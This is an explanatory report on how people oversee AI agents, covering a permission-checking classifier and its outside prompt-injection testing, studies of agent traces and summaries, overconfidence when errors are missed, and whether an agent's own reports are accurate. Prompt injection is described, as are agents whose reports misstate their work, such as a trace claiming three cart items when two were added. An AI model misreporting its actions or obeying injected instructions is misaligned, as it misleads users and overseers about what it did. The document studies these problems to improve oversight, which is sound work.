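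Outside testing has produced mixed results. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test the check with synthetic cases designed to make it fail. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and its miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the cases came from a set Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement went beyond fixing known examples.

Trajectory Labs, another company that Anthropic hired, tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. With the check switched on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models. Without any permission checks, only 0.09% succeeded against the same models, so the check had very few successful attacks to prevent. Against OpenAI's competing agent, which had its own automated reviewer, 5.83% of attempts succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of that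 reviewer shortly before Anthropic's article appeared.

The only independent evaluation of the check, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), is less favorable. It used tasks in which the user's goal was clear but it was deliberately unclear how much she had authorized. The check missed significantly more than the 17% that Anthropic had reported. The result predates the August version, and a test made of ambiguous cases will produce more misses than ordinary work. Still, agents often face ambiguity about what a user has authorized, and a check most needs to be right in those cases. Willison, an independent developer, accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more outside confirmation and points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

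The evidence that a check works better than a long series of prompts is fairly strong for blatant dangers, which hardly any of the testers refused. It's weaker when the right answer depends on what the user meant, as with two subscriptions from one publisher. Anthropic did design the check for similar cases. In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest name. The check should block that, because the user may have meant another job. If it did the same with "Daily Access", the user would get one question about her newspaper instead of one about every click, and she would be more likely to read it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps, but its August figures come only from Claude Code and don't show how often the check would catch an agent cancelling the wrong subscription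 in a browser.

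## Whether a record of the agent's steps helps people find errors

A permission prompt only works if the user is there to answer it. Many people would rather let the agent work alone and check the result afterwards, which requires a trace of its steps. A trace contains far more than a prompt does. If the agent cancelled the newspaper, there is probably a screenshot somewhere in the trace showing "Daily Access". But studies from 2026 suggest that the user could easily miss it. Better-organized traces made people faster and more confident, but there was little sign that they caught more errors.

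### What earlier research on explanations found

Before agents, most AI systems that people had to check gave a single recommendation, and researchers hoped that explanations would help people reject bad recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) describes a test of this idea with about 100 people in each group. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. An AI system gave them a recommendation and showed how confident it was. Some groups also got an explanation, such as highlights on the words that supported the recommendation.

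The explanations didn't make people significantly more accurate on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people got 89% right without an explanation and 88% when the system highlighted words for its recommended answer. Explanations that one of the researchers prepared by hand did no better.

These averages combined two opposite effects. Explaining the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People apparently took the explanation as a reason to agree. Researchers use the term "overreliance" for accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong or unsuited to the user's purpose.

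A trace could do better than these explanations, because it lists actions that the user can check against the websites the agent visited.

### Four visits to an aquarium

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of traces, or records of an agent's steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some familiarity with agents. All three studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its screen shows the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, regular screenshots and, while the agent works, a live view of its browser.

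In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time, because people are likely to do other things while an agent works. They asked the agent to put a pizza in a shopping cart and to list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site. They also asked it to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and planned four visits in a year.

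Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, and the researchers graded their joint result with the agent. That result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

The calculation for the aquarium is simple:

savings = 4 × (2 × adult ticket + five-year-old's ticket + two-year-old's ticket) − price of the passes

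Finding the right prices was harder. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Because the family goes four times, an estimate $5 too low makes the savings $20 too low. Yet the main steps look the same as in a correct run: the agent visits the site, collects prices, multiplies and subtracts.

The aquarium also charges different prices on different days. Three participants noticed this, and each wanted a different solution, such as using the average price or only weekend prices. Washington residents pay a separate rate, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Two participants noticed that assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

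Strict marking doesn't explain the poor results. The researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else, so an answer with non-resident prices could still count as correct.

Participants could see the whole trace, but many found it repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. Several looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong. This habit doesn't catch a price the agent has estimated, because a sensible estimate produces a believable total. Others saw a warning sign and ignored it. One noticed that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it".

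Reading the trace didn't always help people find errors either. In the failed pizza attempt, the participant believed the trace's record that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart held only two. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) treats the accuracy of an agent's own reports and how people read them as separate problems.

This first study had no group without a trace, so it can't show how much the trace helped. Some failures also came from the agent's limits, since even people who noticed the estimated price couldn't get the right answer. The study does show that people with some knowledge of agents can miss errors that change the result, even with a full record available.

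### How a reasonable process hides a wrong result

One explanation is that traces are too long. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined each step of 96 web agent runs. The runs averaged about 12 steps, of which only three contained anything a reader would need to check the answer. The rest were mostly scrolling, loading pages and failed attempts.

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore tested three ways to summarize a trace. The 12 participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, reviewed tasks the agent had already finished and decided whether each answer was right or wrong, or whether there was too little information to tell. They could also read the full trace next to the summary.

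- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The text with citations explained the answer in prose and linked phrases to screenshots.
- The checklist listed what a correct answer required, with a tick for each requirement met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
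|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Text with citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

The checklist looks best, but it beat the flowchart by only six judgments. Each summary also had its own three tasks, so the wrong answers shown with the flowchart may have been harder to spot. The marking differed too, because "too little information" counted as correct for both of the wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other summaries. People spent about a third longer with the checklist and consulted the original trace more often, so some of its advantage may come from extra checking.

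People's reasons for their mistakes are more informative than these percentages. Six of the 12 participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did". Four participants, including three of those six, accepted a wrong answer because the summary contained evidence. One explained that "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of".

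A sensible process makes a right answer somewhat more likely, but agents often follow a sensible process when they are wrong too. Suppose an agent gets 30 of 100 tasks wrong, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of the runs that end right and 80% of those that end wrong (all invented figures). Then 66.5 right runs and 24 wrong ones would look reasonable. If a user accepted only those runs, 27% of the answers she accepted would be wrong, compared with 30% if she accepted everything.

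Reviewing the agent's steps works best when the plan is missing a step. One task asked for hikes in Yellowstone recommended by people with children, and a participant caught the error by noticing in the summary that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. A step done badly is much harder to spot, because a summary can list "looked up the ticket price" whether the agent found the price or guessed it.

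The same thing could happen with the subscriptions. The agent's steps look equally reasonable whether it cancels the puzzle app or the newspaper. A flowchart that showed the steps without the subscription's name would omit the one detail the user needs.

The record often contains the detail needed to find an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures concern agents rather than people, but a person reading the same record would have the same clue and could overlook it for similar reasons.

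Hiding the process altogether also has drawbacks. Some participants found the checklist confusing because they couldn't see how its items fitted into the agent's work, and others used the process to find errors. The researchers therefore combined the checklist with the trace.

### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

The third study compared an ordinary trace with the combined display, which listed requirements and assumptions. Clicking on one took the user to the relevant screenshot and highlighted text. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark that it was unknown whether it had, and a red cross that something contradicted the requirement. The researchers again wrote the summaries by hand, following the trace, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it.

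Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. In one wrong answer, the agent named only one of the three members of Apple's board who had not held top executive jobs elsewhere when they joined. Participants could search the web themselves and had about five minutes per answer. They rated their confidence from 1 (not at all confident) to 7 (extremely confident).

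| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people caught a wrong answer | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Average confidence when people missed a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

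The paper doesn't report how many wrong answers people caught, but its averages imply that they caught exactly as many with the new display as with the ordinary trace. The four-point gain in accuracy came entirely from people accepting two right answers they would otherwise have rejected. Avoiding such false alarms is useful, but catching errors matters more for oversight.

People who missed an error also felt surer of themselves with the new display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues give this difference as a Hedges' g of 0.85. This measure divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores, then shrinks the result slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate it:

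g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, s is the pooled standard deviation, and J is the correction for small samples. For confidence in missed errors, the effect size is 0.96 × (4.82 − 3.64) / 1.34 ≈ 0.85, which is large by the usual cutoffs (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large).

The estimated effect on confidence is large but very uncertain, because it comes from so few people. Its 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be very large or close to zero. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 22 ratings as independent although they came from at most 12 people. The researchers also made several comparisons, and one of them could have turned out large by chance.

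When people caught an error, the effect on their speed was −0.65, with an interval that just includes zero. The estimated effect on overall accuracy was 0.18, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display could make people considerably better at judging answers, or somewhat worse. A standard power calculation suggests that reliably detecting an effect of 0.18 would take roughly 240 people in a study like this one.

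Six of the 12 people in the second study accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. This shows that the mistake happens, but 12 people are too few to show how common it is. A 95% interval for the share of similar people who would make it runs from 21% to 79%.

Another research team, Zhang and colleagues, found much the same pattern with a different display they built, called HANSEL. It picks out the web pages that an agent's answer depended on, reopens them as live pages with the agent's filters and searches still in place, and highlights the evidence in red. Fourteen people each did four tasks with HANSEL and four with a display that offered ordinary links to the agent's sources. Both displays included the full trace.

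With HANSEL, people took an average of 130 seconds on tasks they answered correctly, down from 168 without it. Average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants submitted the right one in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Overall accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% without it, but that difference could easily be chance. Some people came very close to trusting the agent because its process seemed reasonable. Zhang and colleagues observed that they mainly checked whether the agent had taken the actions they expected, without examining whether those actions were correct.

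Neither study rules out that a better trace could help people catch errors. *ReTrace* (2025), which tested visual versions of an AI model's reasoning, also found no gain in accuracy, but its questions were so easy that people got nearly all of them right with the plain text. It is safer to conclude that the gains in speed and confidence were large enough for small studies to detect, but any gain in catching errors was not.

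Everyday users might do worse than these participants. Many people in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did the task themselves in the browser, which is a reliable way to check an answer but defeats the purpose of having an agent. Several said they wouldn't do this in ordinary life. The summaries were also written by hand, and were probably better than software would produce.

### Right for the task but wrong for the user

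The errors discussed so far have mostly been failures to do what the user asked. An agent can also do exactly what she asked and produce a result that doesn't suit her. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) calls a result task-valid if it satisfies the task as the user worded it, and user-valid if it also fits her circumstances and preferences, including those she didn't mention.

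In one example, a teacher asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children aged seven to nine and six adults. When the agent returns a price, she reads the trace, confirms that the price matches the website and fits the budget, and has the agent buy the tickets. On arrival, she has to pay a surcharge because the agent assumed that all the children lived in the state. The price is task-valid, since nothing in her request contradicts it, but it is wrong for her class.

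The teacher checked the trace properly, but it didn't help because comparing the agent's steps with the website could only confirm that the agent had reported a real price. To find the problem, she needed to know that the agent had made a choice about residency, that another choice was possible, and that it would change the price. She also had to connect this with where the children lived, which only she knew.

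A list of steps seldom provides all of that, and sometimes it omits the choice itself. On the Seattle Aquarium's website, visitors tick a box to claim the resident price. In the earlier studies, the agent consistently left the box unticked, which a list of actions wouldn't record. The Seattle Children's Museum puts all its prices on one page, and there the same agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington. It apparently took whichever option the page made easiest, and neither trace would necessarily look odd.

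The puzzle app could cause a similar problem if the user has paid for a full year and the publisher offers two buttons, "Cancel now" and "Cancel at renewal". Both do what she asked, but if the agent presses the first, she loses the remaining months she has paid for. The trace might show "clicked 'Cancel now'", which looks correct unless she knows about the other button.

A trace can expose this kind of error if the agent states its assumption, which is a good reason to include assumptions in a checklist. The third trace study probably understated their value. Participants were judging other people's questions against fixed answers, so no assumption could contradict their own circumstances. Several said that the list of assumptions would be more useful in everyday life than in the study. Zhang and colleagues went further in removing this difficulty by specifying in their version of the museum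 question that the family lived in Washington State.

Even when an agent states an assumption, the user may not apply what she knows. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) describes a hiring experiment that tested how people use information an AI system lacks. In the experiment, 752 participants judged 40 job candidates with advice from an AI system. For the last 20 candidates, participants also saw a score for how well the candidate's personality fitted the job. They knew that the AI system couldn't see this score, which was the best predictor of who would be hired.

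The extra score raised people's accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when the AI system showed only its recommendation, and by 15.0 points when it also showed extensive reasoning. People with the score agreed with the system 77% of the time without the reasoning and about 82% of the time with it. They still used what they knew, but somewhat less when they saw the reasoning. The experiment tested reasoning about a single decision, not an agent's trace, so the effect may be a different size for a trace. But like that reasoning, a trace gives the user a plausible account that leaves out any information about her that the agent doesn't have.

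More capable agents will avoid many of the other errors. The second trace study used OpenAI's GPT-4o and the third used GPT-5, and newer models would probably find more of the right prices. They would still have to guess where the family lives if the user didn't say and they had no other way to find out. An agent could ask, but asking about every assumption would again give users too many prompts.

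### Showing what the agent didn't do

An Agentic Path Map shows the user several ways the agent could have carried out the task, with the result of each. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the idea with 48 people who knew some statistics, and gave them two questions about data. One was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. The other was whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight.

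Each question had nine defensible analyses, which differed in choices such as the statistical model and the other factors it took into account. Their results ranged from a positive effect to a negative one. Participants stated their beliefs before and after seeing AI-generated results. For one question, they saw only the analysis with the highest or lowest result. For the other, half saw all nine analyses and half saw only those with the lowest, middle and highest results.

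The researchers measured how far people moved towards an extreme result using the weight of advice, a standard measure from research on how people take advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a user expects annual passes to save her $40. The agent estimates $100, and she changes her estimate to $85. Her weight of advice is (85 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.75, because she moved three quarters of the way from her estimate to the agent's. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

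Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets on people who received advice about numbers. On average, people moved 32% of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's when the adviser sounded poor, 37% when nothing indicated the adviser's quality, and 48% when the adviser sounded good. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* points out that an average can be misleading because people may use a mixture of strategies. An average of 30% could come from everyone moving a little, or from most people ignoring the advice while a few adopt it.

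The table gives the estimated effects of showing several analyses instead of one, and nine instead of three, with uncertainty ranges in brackets. Mental load is on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Measure | Several analyses instead of one | Nine instead of three |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice on an extreme result | −0.28 (−0.41 to −0.15) | −0.08 (−0.25 to 0.10) |
| Review time in seconds | +138 (103 to 173) | +26 (−64 to 115) |
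| Mental load from the difficulty of the material | +0.67 (0.24 to 1.09) | +0.35 (−0.56 to 1.24) |
| Mental load from the way it was presented | +0.41 (0.01 to 0.80) | +0.11 (−0.77 to 0.97) |

People relied much less on an extreme result when they saw alternatives. A drop of 0.28 would take the user in the example from a weight of 0.75 to 0.47, so she would end up at about $68 instead of $85. The standardized effect was −0.63, which the paper calls very large, though it would be medium by the cutoffs in the earlier trace studies. Final beliefs also tended to be closer to the middle of the nine results.

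The alternatives made the work harder and added 138 seconds. That delay is reasonable for an important decision, but a user might be able to cancel a subscription herself in less time. The alternatives changed people's best guesses more than how sure they were. People hardly widened the range of answers they considered plausible, even though they had just seen analyses that disagreed about the direction of the effect.

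Showing nine analyses instead of three brought little clear benefit. Only 24 people saw each version, so the ranges are wide and a moderate difference remains possible. The three analyses were also well chosen. They included both extremes and the middle, so the researchers had to know all nine results to pick them. An agent that did the same would save the user some reading but would still have to work through every alternative.

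People needed help thinking of alternatives. When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific different model or factor. This strongly supports the argument about user-valid results, because someone reading a trace has to work out what else the agent could have done.

The experiment measured how much people relied on an extreme result, not whether they caught errors. All nine analyses were defensible, so there was no single right answer, and nothing in the participants' own circumstances made one analysis right for them. The researchers deliberately chose the most extreme result for the single display. If an agent happened to produce a middling result, seeing the alternatives would probably make less difference. The researchers also discarded some very high and low values for the weight of advice, which they hadn't planned to do.

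A study of science and mathematics problems gives some support for showing the other side. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people AI answers to exam questions too hard for them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
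|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The AI model's reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

The last column is derived from the accuracy figures in the paper. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them. This is a little harsh, because the trace helped people recognize right answers, and overall accuracy was 60% both with the trace and with arguments on both sides. But only the arguments on both sides led people to accept wrong answers less often than they did with no explanation, and a six-point difference could be chance in groups of 25.

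Other designers have started to include rejected options in the trace itself. Atlas, a workspace for researchers who leave agents running for hours, displays a run as a tree of the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, had 14 researchers compare it with an ordinary chat transcript and list of files. Participants felt they understood the agent's decisions better with Atlas and found the work much less demanding. This suggests that extra alternatives don't always feel like a burden, at least compared with a very long transcript. However, these are participants' own ratings, which don't measure whether they found more mistakes.

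Path maps work better for questions than for actions. An agent can look up both the resident and non-resident prices and let the family pick the right one afterwards. But it can't cancel the puzzle app in two ways and let the user choose later, so it would have to find out what each button does and show the user both options before pressing either.

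## Why people feel sure when they have missed the error

A missed error usually feels the same as a correct result. Suppose an agent should have cancelled a user's puzzle app but cancelled her newspaper instead, and she reads the final summary without noticing. She sees nothing wrong, just as she would if the agent had cancelled the app, so she can't use her confidence to tell whether the agent made a mistake. In the third trace study, people who missed an error felt more confident with the better-organized display.

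Dissanayake and colleagues studied this problem in detail in their experiment with programmers and a coding agent.

### Confident programmers, faulty code

Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each did six short tasks. In each task, an agent wrote a single function, such as one that merges overlapping class times in the same room. Two of the functions were correct. Two had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment exposed the problem. Two had a hidden defect that the checks missed. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could submit their work only after it passed the checks, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

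Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the study had results (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those 34 cases were almost half of the 71.

In the first three tasks, people were nearly as confident when they missed the defect (4.12 on average) as when they fixed it (4.30). Their confidence also varied little between easy and hard tasks. It averaged 4.5 on the easiest task, where nine of 12 people succeeded, and 4.1 on a task where only one of 12 fixed the function for class times, which wrongly merged back-to-back classes.

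The time people spent was a better sign of whether they had caught the defect. They took 10.8 minutes on average when they caught it and 5.8 when they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into repairing the code, so the figures don't show that the others would have caught the defect with another five minutes of checking. People who fixed the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), probably because they were reading or thinking. Typing speed and mouse movement didn't distinguish the two groups, so counting activity would be a poor way for a product to measure oversight.

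Experience with agents made no detectable difference, but programming skill did. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experienced users know that subtle bugs can pass review, but knowing this doesn't show them which code to doubt. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 named such bugs as a leading concern.

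### Where the checking failed

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did their own checking beyond the required check, and the researchers traced how far each attempt got. Their billing task illustrates the stages of checking. The function had to total each member's charges by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and leaving out cancelled charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds.

Suppose a member has an approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $30. The faulty code correctly gives $50, so this test doesn't expose the defect. A test with an approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 does, because the total should be zero and the code still gives $50. The counts in the table cover all six tasks, and the billing examples illustrate each stage.

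| How far the checking got | What this means in the billing task | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Required check only | Handing in the code as soon as it passes | 6 |
| Generic checking | Rerunning the supplied example, or asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Specific test of the wrong risk | Testing a cancelled charge | 5 |
| Revealing evidence, misread | Testing a refund, seeing $50 and accepting it | 5 |
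| Defect recognized but not fixed | Noticing the refund problem but failing to correct it | 4 |
| Defect fixed | Making the code subtract refunds | 28 |

The hardest part of catching an error was thinking of what to look for. In two thirds of the misses (29 of 43), no one had yet tested for a particular mistake. Once participants had evidence that exposed the defect, they recognized it in 30 of 35 cases. One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, so they tried it, and the code failed. Another ran the available tests and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

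The user with two subscriptions could fail in the same ways. If she rereads the summary or asks the agent whether it cancelled the right one, her checking is generic. She would find the mistake if she opened her newspaper account to see whether the subscription is still active. A display that suggested this test might help her more than a longer record of clicks. Dissanayake and colleagues propose that products explain what it means when a check passes and point out requirements that nobody has tested, but they haven't tried this.

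The 39% is not an estimate of how many errors programmers catch at work, because the tasks were short, the researchers planted the defects, and participants had little to lose if the code was wrong. Success also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect.

### After a visible failure

An obvious failure gives people a reason to doubt the agent. Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 people, one of whom recalled that an AI system had cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. A single success may have restored their trust.

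The 9% is very uncertain because it represents one success in 11 tasks, done by six people. The 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 41%, and that assumes the tasks were independent, although some people did more than one. Overall, participants fixed about four in ten hidden defects, whether the visible failure came before or after them. That comparison is also hard to interpret, because everyone had seen a visible failure by the second half of the experiment.

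Feedback seemed to have a larger effect. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They had fixed 28% of the hidden defects before this feedback, and they fixed 51% afterwards. They did extra checking just as often as before but recognized more defects. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and one participant said the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Average confidence on these tasks hardly changed (4.17 before the feedback and 4.09 after), even though participants fixed many more of the defects. Few users outside a laboratory get a report on the errors they have missed.

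### Feeling in control

Everyone in this experiment had a display, so it can't show that the passing checks made people confident. Privacy research suggests one way a display could have that effect. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013) found that giving people more control over their information can lead them to take greater risks with it, which they call a control paradox.

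In their first experiment, 132 students answered 40 questions for a new campus networking site. Some learned that the site would publish their profile, and others that it would publish half of the profiles, chosen at random. The second group faced half the risk of exposure but answered only 62% of the intrusive questions, compared with 81% in the first group. The researchers conclude that the random draw reduced people's sense of control, and that this affected them more than the lower risk did.

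Another experiment asked 134 students about behavior such as stealing and taking drugs. Some read that answering a question gave the researchers permission to publish the answer. Others gave permission by ticking a box. Nobody had to answer any question, so both groups could keep answers private, but people with a box agreed to publish more. They agreed to publish the most when every question had its own box. Everyone in one group also agreed to let the researchers publish their gender, age and country of birth, which would make them much easier to identify.

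Brandimarte and colleagues suggest that people focus on the risk they control, that of releasing information, and neglect what others might do with it later. They compare this to people who feel safer driving than flying because they hold the wheel. A further experiment with 200 students fits this explanation. Expecting faculty members to see their profiles made students less likely to answer intrusive questions, but the effect was weaker when students knew the site would publish their profiles.

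An agent's "Allow" and "Stop" buttons could have a similar effect. They let the user control whether the next step happens, and she may pay less attention to whether it is right. This is only an analogy, because the students were disclosing information, not checking anyone's work. The researchers also acknowledge that they had no objective standard for how much the students should have revealed.

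### Watching the work happen

People also value a result more when they can see the effort behind it. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, had 118 people search for flights on two simulated travel sites that returned identical results, one instantly and the other after 30 or 60 seconds. When the slow site showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 23% after a 60-second wait. When it showed which airline sites it was searching and the fares it was finding, 62% and 63% preferred it.

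In another experiment, people valued the site more when they could watch it search, but whether it searched 3 other sites or 36 made no significant difference. Buell and Norton found that people who saw the work thought the site had tried harder for them, felt more grateful and rated it more highly.

The effect reversed when the result was visibly poor. On a simulated dating site, showing people the search lowered their ratings when the "perfect match" had an unattractive photo. This reversal offers little protection against an agent's hidden errors, because a result with a hidden error still looks good.

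Two studies suggest that the way an AI system delivers an answer also affects what people think of the answer. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) kept the wording of AI answers fixed and found that delivery alone changed people's judgments. Among answers that appeared gradually, longer waits did not detectably improve those judgments, which agrees with the travel experiments. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that people judged the quality of one model's answers differently depending on the delay. It suggests that a modest pause may make an answer seem more useful, while a long one can seem inefficient.

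All of these studies measured how people valued a service or an answer, not how well they checked it. Still, a trace that scrolls past while the agent works shows the user effort, and it would show just as much if the agent were cancelling the wrong subscription.

### Long reasoning and poor self-assessment

A trace might at least help people judge how well they have done. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 559 people, who each worked on ten logic problems like those in a law school admission test. An AI system helped them but got only five of the ten right. One group saw only its answers, another saw a full reasoning trace followed by a button that revealed the answer, and a third saw a short summary of the reasoning with the answer. At the end, everyone estimated how many problems they had solved correctly.

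| Average | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| People's own estimate | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Overestimate | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Trust in the AI system, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The traces didn't make people rate their own performance significantly higher. All three groups estimated their scores at about eight, but people with the full trace solved fewer problems, so they overestimated themselves more. The trace may not have caused this, however, because it came from a different, smaller model.

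Comparing the first and third groups is fairer, since both used the same model. The summary made people trust the system more, but it didn't clearly change how many problems they solved or how much they overestimated themselves. In every group, including the one that saw no reasoning, people's estimates were almost unrelated to their actual scores, with correlations of 0.10 or less.

An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 such problems to solve with the help of an AI system. The participants scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by four points. Those who knew more about AI assessed themselves less accurately. In the 2026 study, people who said they planned and monitored their thinking more overestimated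 themselves slightly more.

Many people didn't use the reasoning to check the answer. In the full-trace group, 35% said they relied mainly on the AI system for answers, while 21% worked out their own answer first and then compared. Fernandes and colleagues recommend asking users for their own view before showing them the system's reasoning. The button that hid the answer was supposed to encourage this, but the group that had it still did worst, so a product may have to ask users more directly. For example, an agent could ask the user which subscription she expects to remain active before showing her the summary.

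People don't accept every line of reasoning they see, though. In *Seeing the reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that people were more sensitive to how reliable an AI model's reasoning was than to how it appeared on the screen. Participants said they mainly used the reasoning to check answers and decide how far to trust them. This sensitivity helps only when faulty reasoning looks faulty, and in the trace studies it didn't always.

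### When people judge their checking well

The programmers' confidence was a poor guide, but their sense of how thoroughly they had checked was more accurate. Dissanayake and colleagues asked about both after every task. When participants gave themselves a higher thoroughness rating than usual, they had typically spent longer on the task and run the code more often. Sixteen people caught one hidden defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher, out of 5, on the task where they caught the defect, and only one rated it lower.

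These thoroughness ratings were linked with time and test runs across all the tasks, including those with no defect to find. Finding a bug may still have raised some ratings by making people feel thorough. The ratings were much less useful for comparing people, because those who generally rated themselves highly didn't necessarily check more than those who rated themselves low. Asking users "Did you check this as carefully as you usually do?" could therefore be more informative than asking "Are you sure?"

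Skipping a check can also be a sensible choice. One programmer said the tasks "felt low stakes", so he or she put in less effort, and several people in the earlier interviews deliberately let an AI system handle work that didn't matter much. Whether this is reasonable depends on what a check is likely to save:

expected saving = p × H × L

Here p is the chance that the agent is wrong, H is the hit rate of the check, and L is the loss that catching the error would prevent. Suppose a user thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent cancelled the wrong subscription, and that looking at her newspaper account would reveal the mistake 90% of the time. If resubscribing would take her 20 minutes, the check saves 0.05 × 0.9 × 20 = 0.9 minutes on average. If the check takes two minutes, she may as well skip it.

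Suppose she would also lose an old discount, bringing her total loss from the mistake to the equivalent of five hours. The same check now saves 13.5 minutes on average, so she should do it. But if a smooth trace and a cheerful summary lead her to believe that the chance of a mistake is only 0.5%, she will estimate the saving at 1.35 minutes and skip the check.

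## Whether the display tells the truth about what the agent did

A user who skips a check because the summary sounds fine is relying on the summary being true. The chain of premises also began by assuming that the display is accurate. Its accuracy depends largely on whether the agent or the surrounding software wrote the text.

### One click in three records

The software that runs an agent keeps a log of its actions. The agent also writes commentary as it works and a summary when it finishes. Suppose the agent mistakes "Daily Access" for the puzzle app and clicks "Confirm cancellation". The entries in this table are invented.

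| Source | What the user might see | What it can get wrong | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's log | Clicked "Confirm cancellation" on the "Daily Access" page | Whether the click had its intended effect | What the agent thought "Daily Access" was |
| Agent's commentary | "This is the puzzle subscription, so I'll cancel it" | Which subscription it is, and why the agent chose it | Doubts, and other options on the page |
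| Agent's summary | "I've cancelled your puzzle app" | Anything, including whether the agent clicked at all | Nearly every step, and the name "Daily Access" |

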